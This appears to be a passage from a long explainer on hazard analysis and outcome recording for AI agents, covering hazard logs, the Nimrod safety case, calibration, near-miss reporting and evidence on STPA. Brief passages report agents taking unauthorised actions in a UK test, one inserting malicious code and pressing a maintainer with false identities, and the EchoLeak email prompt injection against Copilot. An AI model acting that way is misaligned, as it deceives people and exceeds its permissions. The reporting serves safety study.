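To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modelled the system in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model contains the tools, the messages between them, the labels and the order of steps. A condition called `private_leak` is true whenever private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then searches every sequence of steps, up to a set size, for one that makes the condition true.

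Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found none, and harmless sequences such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants were still possible. The harmless sequences matter because a system that blocked everything would also pass the leak test.

The search was exhaustive, but only within its bounds and only for the model. An analyser that checks all sequences of up to ten steps, for example, can't find a leak that needs eleven. The proof also assumes that labels are correct and that tools behave only as described. An email service that attaches the user's full schedule to every message would still leak it. When Doshi and colleagues published the work, they had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a running agent, and they planned to measure notification fatigue later.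 Their check shows that the rules can be consistent and useful together, but it doesn't show how often a deployed calendar agent would leak.

### The second pass

A mitigation changes the system, so the team has to reassess the remaining risk and look for hazards that the mitigation has created. In the database example, option C can lose customers' changes, even though it looked safe because the agent works on a copy. Suppose the agent makes the copy at 02:00 and swaps it in at 02:40. If a customer changes her address at 02:15, the application writes the new address to the original table and confirms the change, but the swap restores her old address. If customers make one change every two minutes, the repair loses 20 changes, and nobody sees an error message.

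The order of preference applies to this new hazard too. Making the table read-only during the repair would remove the hazard, but the shop would then turn away new customers for 40 minutes. A less disruptive design records every change customers make during the repair and applies those changes to the copy just before the swap, while the table is locked for a few seconds.

Suppose each lost change costs $50, and an unprotected repair loses $1,000 worth of changes. With the record of changes in place, the team estimates that one repair in 200 will still lose them, an expected loss of $5 per repair. The lock also makes one checkout fail during each repair, which costs $40. The total is $45, far less than $1,000, but a team that reassessed only the original hazard would have recorded $5 and missed the $40 added by the mitigation.

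Mitigations can also have less obvious side effects. If the application is still producing wrong entries, the record will carry them over to the repaired copy. Keeping the old table for a week makes the swap reversible, but it also keeps the details of any customer who asks the company to erase them that week. The team can stop when another pass finds only risks it would accept without further mitigations.

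### A hazard log entry

By this stage, one hazard has several mitigations, some of which create hazards of their own. A *hazard log* records which mitigations address each hazard and which hazards they create. Published lists of AI safeguards often lack these links. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and found that many did not specify what type of risk they were meant to address. A company that adopts a safeguard from such a list may not know what protection it would lose by removing it.

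For the lost changes, a complete entry might read as follows. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | H-07, open since 3 March |
| Hazard | The live customer table lacks changes that the application has confirmed to customers |
| Harm | Parcels go to old addresses, and new customers can't log in |
| Cause | The application writes to the original table while the agent repairs a copy, and the swap then replaces the original |
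| Risk before mitigation | Nearly every repair loses about 20 changes, at a cost of $1,000 |
| Mitigations | (1) The database records all changes from before the copy begins, and the swap program applies them to the copy. (2) The swap program locks the table, compares the copy with the record and refuses to swap if anything is missing. (3) The old table stays available, read-only, for seven days |
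| Owner | Priya Nair, database engineer |
| Test evidence | 10 March: five rehearsals with 200 scripted changes each, and all 1,000 survived. In a sixth, the tester removed one change from the copy, and the program refused to swap |
| Residual risk | About 1 repair in 200 loses changes, through writes that bypass the record. This figure is a judgment, not a test result |
| Related hazards | H-08: the lock interrupts a checkout. H-09: the old table keeps data that a customer has asked the company to erase |
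| Status | Mitigations in force. The head of operations accepted the residual risk on 12 March, for this table only, until 12 September |
| Reopen the decision if | A customer reports a missing change; a new program starts writing to the table; anyone alters the database or the swap program; a repair takes more than two hours; the agent gains permission to change the record or bypass the swap program |

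The test evidence is weaker than 1,000 surviving changes might suggest, because a fault in the record would probably affect a whole repair and there were only five clean repairs. A system that failed 45 per cent of the time would still pass five in a row about one time in twenty. The sixth rehearsal is arguably more informative, because it shows that the barrier can stop a bad swap. Neither the five repairs nor the sixth rehearsal covers a write that never reaches the record, so a new program that writes to the table is a reason to check again.

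### Who may close an entry or accept the risk

Closing an entry and accepting its risk are different decisions. The British Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* says that staff should close and mark hazards no longer relevant but never delete them, and should keep the log for the system's life. H-07 stays open because the company still repairs live tables this way. If the company retired the customer table, staff could close the entry, but the next team to attempt a copy-and-swap could still read it.

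Accepting a risk means that someone with the authority to do so agrees to operate with the risk that remains. In American defence programmes, a separate instruction defines who has that authority, according to the Department of Defense. The department's *System Safety* lists verifying that a risk has fallen as a step before accepting it. The British Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* puts safety decisions before a committee whose chair holds formally delegated responsibility. Its quorum must include the project's safety manager, the design organisation, a customer representative and the author of the safety case report.

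A small software company can't convene all those people for one table, but it can make sure the engineer who built the fix isn't the only person who judges it. For H-07, the owner maintains the mitigations, a second engineer runs the rehearsals, and the head of operations, who is accountable for customers' losses, accepts the risk. The agent should not be able to edit the entry, because a mistaken agent could close the hazard that its own mistake creates.

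### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it started in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot-air duct.

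The aircraft had a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was in both.

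An open entry is acceptable in itself, since it shows that work remains. But at meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

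The safety case also contained false statements about the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, a British regulator's guide, lists several:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
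| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and maintained Nimrods could have corrected much of this. But operators at the aircraft's base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the original safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Haddon-Cave said the analysis had become a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. He recommended bringing safety cases in-house, making them more focused and renaming them "Risk Cases". BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave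 Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

The problem also occurs outside aviation. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose food-safety plan claimed that meat cooled at a physically impossible speed, an error that inspectors also missed. The Military Aviation Authority quotes a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happens in practice. For an AI agent, a log might list a tool call as blocked even though nobody has ever tried to make it. An auditor can check whether the block exists by sending the forbidden command to a test copy of the system.

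## What can be learned from recorded outcomes?

After several hundred repairs, the team can compare its predictions with what happened, if it recorded them beforehand. A single repair can't show whether the team was right to put the chance of losing customers' changes at 1 in 200, because a repair that goes well is consistent with almost any estimate. Sending a forbidden command to a test system doesn't check that estimate either, since it only shows whether one safeguard works.

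### What to write down

A hazard log follows a hazard for the life of the system, whereas an outcome record covers one action. For a repair of the customer table, it might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm predicted | Data that the application has confirmed to a customer is missing from the live table |
| Alternatives, with the chance of that harm | A, delete and rebuild: 5%. B, edit in place: 2%. C, repair a copy and swap: 0.5%. D, call an engineer: 0.1% |
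| Action taken, and why | C, at 02:00 on 14 April. D would have left wrong addresses in use overnight |
| Mitigations in force | The record of changes, the lock during the swap, and the old table for seven days |
| Model and setting | The exact model version, the agent's instructions, its tools and its permissions |
| Result | No data missing. The swap program refused the first attempt because one change had not reached the copy |
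| Watched until | 14 May: a comparison with the old table on 21 April, then customers' complaints |

The first row has to be specific, because people could argue afterwards about whether a single complaint counted as "something goes wrong". The last row matters because "no harm" after an hour is a much weaker result than after a month.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log outcomes along with the plans that an agent rejected. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also ask for the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. They want this information to find the causes of incidents. Testing a scenario analysis also requires the predicted probabilities, which nobody can honestly reconstruct once the result is known.

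### Calibration and the Brier score

Estimates are *calibrated* if events given a 2 per cent chance happen about 2 per cent of the time. Suppose a team gave each of 500 actions a 2 per cent chance of harm. The team should then expect 500 × 0.02 = 10 harmful results, but the records contain 22. If the estimates were right and the actions independent, the chance of 22 or more harmful results would be below 1 in 1,000, so the estimates were too low. Fourteen harmful results would have been weak evidence of this, because correct estimates would still lead to 14 or more about 13 per cent of the time.

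The team should read the 22 records before it doubles every estimate. If 15 of them came from one afternoon when the agent had the wrong permissions, they are closer to one event than to 15, and the other seven give no reason to think that 2 per cent was too low.

Estimates can also be calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose that 10 of the 500 actions did harm, 2 of them among 400 edits and 8 among 100 deletions. An analyst who gave every action 2 per cent would be right on average but couldn't tell a manager which actions to worry about. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell actions apart. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for action i, and oᵢ is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it didn't, the score for N actions is

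B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Three ways of forecasting the same 500 actions would score as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5% for edits, 8% for deletions | 0.0187 |
| 2% for every action | 0.0196 |
| 0% for every action | 0.0200 |

The scores put the forecasters in the right order, but the differences are tiny. Because harm is rare, someone who declared all 500 actions perfectly safe would score almost as well as the honest forecasters. Checking each group separately is therefore also useful, for example by counting how many of the actions rated 8 per cent went wrong. Scores for different sets of actions aren't comparable, since any forecaster will usually score worse on a set with more harm.

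### What a clean record proves

Many teams will have no harmful results to count. If each action has a chance p of doing harm, the chance that n independent actions all cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit, the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably plausible after n harmless actions. This limit is close to 3 ÷ n, which gives the earlier figures for test rebuilds. After 300 harmless rebuilds the limit is about 1 per cent, and supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 of them.

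Only comparable actions count towards n, because an agent's success at reading tables is no evidence of how well it deletes them. An agent that issues 400 commands a day will reach 30,000 commands in 75 days, but if only four a day are deletions, it will need more than 20 years to reach 30,000 deletions.

The actions also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 repairs were spread evenly over 30 tables, and whether a repair failed depended almost entirely on the table. The team would then have roughly 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10 per cent.

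A new model version has a similar effect. If the agent made 270 of the 300 repairs with the previous version, the new version's clean record covers only 30. The earlier repairs are still useful evidence if the two versions behave alike, but the team needs separate evidence that they do. The team may not know about the change, either. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, points out that providers change models without notice, and gives a typical engineer's complaint: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday."

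Changes in the setting can matter more than changes in the model. An agent whose token worked only for web domains could run for years without deleting a storage volume. That record would be no evidence of how the agent would act with a token that allowed it to delete volumes, like the one at PocketOS.

### Harm that the record misses

A team that chooses option C never learns what option A would have done. If it rejects every action that it rates above 5 per cent, it can test its low estimates but not its high ones, so it won't find out if an analyst is far too cautious. Even comparisons between actions that people did take can mislead. If staff call an engineer only for the worst tables, engineers will appear to do more harm than the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that replaying an agent's past work leaves out jobs that somebody turned away before they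 entered the queue. It recommends logging why each job went where it did, so that analysts can allow for the selection. This helps when staff have handled similar cases differently, but not when a rule has excluded every deletion.

Successful mitigations hide hazards too. Suppose that in 100 repairs the swap program refuses three bad swaps and customers lose nothing. The results column shows "no harm" 100 times, so a manager may decide that the program is unnecessary. Counting the refusals helps correct this mistake. If the program catches 99 per cent of bad swaps, three refusals in 100 repairs suggest about three losses in 10,000 repairs with it and three in 100 without it. Public accounts seldom contain this information. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events, and for 390 of them the sources did not report how the safeguards had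 performed.

Harm may also appear late, or the people keeping the record may never hear of it. A customer whose record has reverted to an old address will find out when a parcel goes missing, and she may blame the courier. By then the logs could have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and longer for policy violations, and that some approved customers could arrange for no storage. They suggest keeping logs longer where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases.

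### Partial remedies

A team that won't try option A on live customers can try it in simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests customer-service agents this way before release. A batch of 100 simulated runs took under ten minutes, and the simulations caught failed tool calls. But tools that would make changes returned synthetic answers, so the tests did not cover their real side effects. Simulating option A this way would show the team whether the agent chooses to delete the table, but not whether the backup loads.

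*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares estimates made before a model's release with how the model behaved in use. Simulated deployment gave informative estimates of how often models misbehaved, and did better than baselines built on adversarially selected data from real use. This is close to the calibration test described above, but it measures only how often a model misbehaves, which is one step in a scenario that ends in harm.

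Trials on copied traffic are more realistic. The operator runs the new system on copies of live customer requests while the old system keeps serving the customers. These trials can still have real effects. *FIRE* (2026) explains that they reach other systems the live service depends on, and that engineers can isolate some of these but only monitor others. For example, a copied request to change an address might send the customer a second confirmation email.

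A recording also contains only what has already happened. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) describes a simulation based on three days of traffic with millions of requests. Many ordinary events had not yet occurred in the order that does damage. For example, a recording of that length may well not include a customer who changes her address one second before the swap.

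In a staged release, the agent starts with a few small tables and gets more as results come in. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises requiring evidence from "shadow" runs (on copied work, with no effect on anyone) and "canary" runs (on a small share of live work) before giving a system more authority. A first stage of 300 repairs will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. It will also miss problems that appear only at larger scale, such as 40 agents locking the same table at once.

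Delayed review, in which someone checks the result again after a month or a quarter, takes the least effort of these measures. It works only while there is something to compare the result with, which in this case means the seven days before the old table is deleted.

### Near misses in aviation

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, through luck or a late intervention. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than accidents. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, explains that the case for collecting them rests on the assumption that near misses and accidents have the same causes.

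American aviation has the best-known reporting system. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but it had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, to run a reporting system, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and staff remove anything that could identify the reporter.

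According to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could act on them. NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981 and to the beginnings of the collision-warning system that airliners carry. These claims come from the people who run the system, who concede that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". They also do not verify the reports.

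More independent evidence is mixed. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. An event of that last kind looks like a success, so someone has to explain why it nearly failed.

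A midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 shows how little a report can achieve on its own. An Army helicopter hit an airliner, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, describes the data recorded before it in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. In under five years, pilots had filed 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. Automatic tracking showed that helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

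The FAA's software also generated 874 reports of potentially risky operations around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the agency's reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules. There is some evidence that tower staff had identified the place where the aircraft later collided as a hotspot and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, with little success. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames the FAA for insufficient analysis and for failing to act in time.

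Analysts could also use the tracking data to calculate how often close encounters happened. They couldn't do this with the pilots' voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. WFDD, an American public radio station, gives the number of commercial operations at the airport over the same period as 944,179, compared with 15,214 close encounters, or about one encounter for every 62 operations. Analysts could have compared that rate with those at other airports or followed it over time.

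Hospitals copied the idea of incident reporting, and their results suggest that collecting reports is easier than acting on them. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3 per cent of reported incidents led to written recommendations for preventing a recurrence. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* adds that many reports only describe hazards the organisation already understands, and that the money might be better spent on removing those hazards.

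### Records and near misses of AI agents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a reporting system for AI and cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. So far, near misses are almost absent from the public record of AI agents. Of the 92 failures without an attacker that Kumar and colleagues found, 87 did harm. If agents are like aircraft in this respect, there must have been many more failures that did none. Hospitals have a milder version of the problem. In *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, near misses made up only about a quarter of the reports.

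The registry is also easy to misread. Among events in which a generative AI agent acted, 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous agents caused harm, compared with 8 per cent of those involving agents that needed a person's approval. This difference is weaker evidence for requiring approval than it appears, because 23 of the 25 approval cases were flaws that researchers had disclosed or demonstrated, which rarely harm anyone, while more than half of the autonomous cases came from real use. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading such figures as failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

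Tests can supply a rate because testers count every run. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The 8 per cent rate doesn't apply to ordinary products, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The article proposes a shared record for such events, which American guidance of October 2026 calls "control incidents". The record would cover the agent's assignment and tools, the action that went beyond them, how it was detected and contained, any effects on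 third parties, and the conditions for resuming work.

Learning from recorded outcomes depends on logs that people can trust. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. *NovaFabric* seals each run so that readers can detect tampering, and lets engineers replay and compare runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the log to a blockchain.

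*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) objects that a log made by the operator's own software is still like a logbook written by the crew. An aircraft's flight recorder is trustworthy because someone else builds and seals it, and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding evidence from a secure hardware component that the operator did not make. This can help show that a log is genuine, but people may still fail to act on it, as they did with the warnings about Reagan National, which nobody had tampered with.

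Investigators need logs to establish why an incident happened. When Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant, they could only list possible causes. Copilot might have failed to recognise the hidden instructions as an attack, or it might have recognised them and complied anyway. Each cause would need a different repair, but there was not enough public information to tell which was right.

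It is hard to decide how much of this to share. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that standard reports should use broad categories instead of free text, to protect privacy. It cites European aviation, where people are legally required to report but are protected from punishment, and names are removed. But ASRS keeps its reporters' narratives, with identifying details removed, and describes them as an exceptionally rich source. Broad categories would lose that detail, as a short list of hazards does.

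## Does hazard analysis before deployment prevent accidents?

Outcome records let a company check its own predictions, but they can't show what would have happened if nobody had done the analysis. Most people in the field assume that it helps. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey in which 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before deployment. The evidence is thinner than that agreement suggests. It is also easy to misread, because "hazard analysis works" can mean any of four things:

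- analysts who use the method find real hazards;
- different teams find the same hazards;
- their estimates of likelihood and severity are accurate;
- organisations that use the method have fewer accidents.

One of these can be true without the others. In the database example, one team might list "the backup is stale" while another overlooks it. Both might misjudge how likely it is. If nobody reads the list, the company might delete the table anyway.

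For a long time hardly anyone tested any of the four. *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis in the Chemical Industry* (Suokas, 1988) noted that people often called such analyses incomplete and inaccurate, but had no sound basis for this criticism because researchers had done so little scientific evaluation of the methods. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) still found little evidence on whether analysts agree with each other or get the right answer.

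### Checking the methods against real accidents

One test of hazard analysis is whether it would have found the causes of past accidents. Suokas applied this test to HAZOP and to work safety analysis, a method for studying jobs, in his 1985 Finnish dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. He also had analysts study the same object separately and compared their results with those of other methods. He judged how much an omission mattered by the number of accidents and days of absence connected with it, and by how many remedial measures each method led to.

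Both methods produced a lot of useful information but left obvious gaps. Suokas traced many of the gaps to the way analysts search. He found that HAZOP works more like a rule of thumb than a procedure that anyone could follow to the same result. For example, the guide word "late" prompts a team to consider delays, but the team still has to work out which delay matters.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, estimated how much hazard analysis misses. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. For each contributor to an event, evaluators decided whether a plant-wide analysis would have identified it. The analysis could use HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks at operators' mistakes) or MORT (a large checklist tree that covers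 management as well as equipment). The scores below are roughly the share of contributors that the methods would have found.

| Part of the system | Score |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| People | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All contributors | 0.55 |

The hardest contributors to find were maintenance errors, design errors and cases where operators misjudged the state of the process. The evaluators also expected the methods to cover management and information mostly in general terms. An entry such as "staff may receive poor information" would be true of almost any plant, and nobody could fix the problem without knowing which information and which staff were involved.

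These scores are probably too high because nobody carried out the analyses. The evaluators read the description of the accident and judged whether a team without it would have thought of the cause, and most causes look obvious once they are known. The scores also don't count false alarms. A team that listed ten thousand scenarios might identify every contributor to the accident but produce a list too long for the plant's manager to use.

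Finding 55 per cent of contributors could prevent more than 55 per cent of accidents, because many accidents need several things to go wrong together and removing any one of them is enough. Suppose an accident had three necessary contributors and analysts had an independent 0.55 chance of finding each. They would find at least one in 1 − 0.45³, or about 91 per cent, of such cases. If the company then fixed 70 per cent of what the analysts found, and 80 per cent of the fixes worked, the chance of removing any given contributor would be 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.31, and the chance of preventing the accident would be about 67 per cent. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since one oversight, such as forgetting the night shift, can hide several contributors. But the calculation shows why a method that misses many contributors might still be worth using, and how much the result depends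 on the company making fixes that work.

### Two workshops in one clinic

The most detailed evidence on whether teams agree comes from a health service in north London. Its pharmacists use regular blood tests to set patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Potts and colleagues ran two workshops there on the same day, with the same experienced facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One used SWIFT, a structured form of what-if questioning, and the other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and nobody attended both.

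| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other workshop | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other workshop | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other workshop | 33 | 42 |

(The two figures for shared risks differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had listed whole.)

The HFMEA and SWIFT groups each missed more than half of the risks that the other listed. They disagreed even more about which risks were most important. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to study further. None of them had a full match in the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that somebody would record the wrong dose. Of the three risks that the SWIFT group chose as especially important, the HFMEA group had found two but had not rated them as high.

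Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgment. The two researchers who compared the lists reached only moderate agreement at first (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They then added a category for partial matches and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. Stricter or looser readers would have arrived at different totals, but probably the same conclusion.

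Potts and colleagues also applied the fish-counting formula, treating a partial match as half a match, and estimated that the clinic had about 190 risks. The two workshops together had found roughly 110, leaving about 80 that neither group mentioned. As with any such estimate, the true total is probably higher.

Investigations of past incidents at the clinic had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but neither workshop discussed it much. The HFMEA group raised the question of how well patients understand their treatment, then set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Nobody in either workshop mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples.

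The main reason was that the diagram covered only the tasks under the clinic's own control. Both groups worked carefully through those tasks and rarely looked beyond them. Someone had drawn that boundary before either workshop began, and a more thorough method applied within it would also have missed the hazards outside it.

The experiment was small, and because the two workshops differed in method, length and participants, it can't show which difference caused the disagreement. But a manager deciding whether to rely on one workshop doesn't need to know the cause. Either group would have given her a long, sensible list that left out most of what the other group found. The participants probably wouldn't have warned her, because nine of the ten thought their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

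Potts and colleagues describe a test by Shebl and others in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care. The groups mapped the process similarly, but only a small number of risks appeared on both lists. Even so, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 49 of 62 studies used a single method, and most of the 62 used FMEA.

### Whether the ratings are accurate

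In Shebl's test, the two groups also gave different severity ratings to the risks they had both found. At least one group must have been wrong, though agreement wouldn't have proved that both were right.

A team's results also depend on how it combines its members' scores. Potts and colleagues cite Ashley and Armitage, who found discrepancies between the severity ratings a team agreed on and the average of its members' separate ratings. Suppose five people score the loss of customer records 3, 3, 3, 4 and 9 for severity. The average is 4.4. But if the person who said 9 is the only one who has restored a backup, discussion might persuade the others to accept her figure. With scores of 3 for occurrence and 3 for detection, the risk priority number would be about 40 using the average and 81 using the agreed score, which would put the item in quite different places on the list.

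These are tests of consistency. Testing accuracy requires comparing the estimates with how often things went wrong, and many analyses state their estimates too vaguely for that. The HFMEA group rated likelihood from "rare" to "almost certain". If nobody says whether "possible" means once a month or once a decade, no record of events can show that the rating was wrong. The Nimrod's safety case gave a definite rate for leaking fuel couplings, so people could later tell that it was far too low.

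### The Google pilot

An often-repeated claim about prevention comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a Google service. They identified defects and concluded that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius takes this from *STPA at Google* (Falzone and Thomas, 2021). Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and reviewed Mylius's paper, so one of the people vouching for the claim has a professional interest in the method, though this doesn't make the claim false.

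The phrase "would have prevented" matters more than who wrote it, because the four incidents had already happened and the pilot prevented none of them. The claim assumes that an earlier team would also have found the defects, that managers would have paid to fix them, and that the fixes would have worked. All three assumptions are plausible for an obvious defect, but the first two are much less certain for a subtle one among hundreds of entries.

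*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a later article by Google engineers for the computing association USENIX, describes a case in more detail. The case involves a program that saves money by taking computing capacity away from services that don't use it. In 2021 the program received wrong information about a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that a person could intervene, but it didn't alert anyone that the change was pending. The program then applied the change and caused a significant outage.

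An STPA analyst who asked what could mislead the program would quickly get to the complicated calculation of current use, which had received less attention than the rule for adjusting allowances. The example is good evidence that the method directs people to neglected parts of a system. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict accidents, because the article presents the analysis together with an outage whose cause readers already know.

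The same article reports that in the years since, Google's staff found "hundreds of scenarios" before they led to an outage, and were able to mitigate them. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time. These were predictions about live systems, which makes them better evidence than explanations of old incidents. Nobody outside Google can tell how many of the scenarios would ever have occurred. The article gives no outage rates for the systems that engineers analysed, or for similar systems that they did not analyse.

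The method has also spread slowly. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a three-day workshop whose registration filled within days. About half of those who registered came, and most attendees didn't go on to apply STPA to their own systems. A trial that counted only completed analyses would therefore overstate what a company gets by offering the training.

### Aviation experts and the 737 MAX

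*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an exercise that guarded better against hindsight bias. About 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessment. The organisers waited until afterwards to reveal the problems that had emerged when those systems were in use. The experts had found real flaws that independent teams using standard methods had overlooked.

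This is better evidence than a retrospective claim, but the choice of cases favoured STPA. The problems used for comparison had emerged in operation after the standard assessment missed them, so the older methods could not have outperformed STPA. A fair comparison would also include systems where a standard method had caught the flaw, and check whether STPA caught it too.

The experts also answered a question about the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Most believed that STPA would catch its automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice. Their opinion is informed, but they gave it years after the crashes, when the aircraft's faults were well known. Thomas and Van Houdt add that some regulators and industry groups had used STPA to identify the aircraft's vulnerabilities before they received the investigators' findings,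 though these groups probably also knew that there were problems to find.

The aircraft had been certified, which shows that passing an assessment is not enough to prevent accidents. The experts complained that certification deals poorly with hidden assumptions about how people and automation will behave. If an analyst wrongly assumes that a pilot will recognise a fault and respond correctly, the conclusion can be wrong even if every later step is sound. STPA is meant to expose such assumptions, but a survey can't establish whether a team working under commercial pressure would have challenged the right one before any crash.

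Their report also describes a case closer to a real prediction. Around 2014, engineers at Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had already been designed, approved and flown for two years. They found 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. Other aircraft had systems with the same purpose that had been developed without STPA. In two separate events, one of those systems shut down both engines during operation. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, both shutdowns happened as the earlier analysis had predicted.

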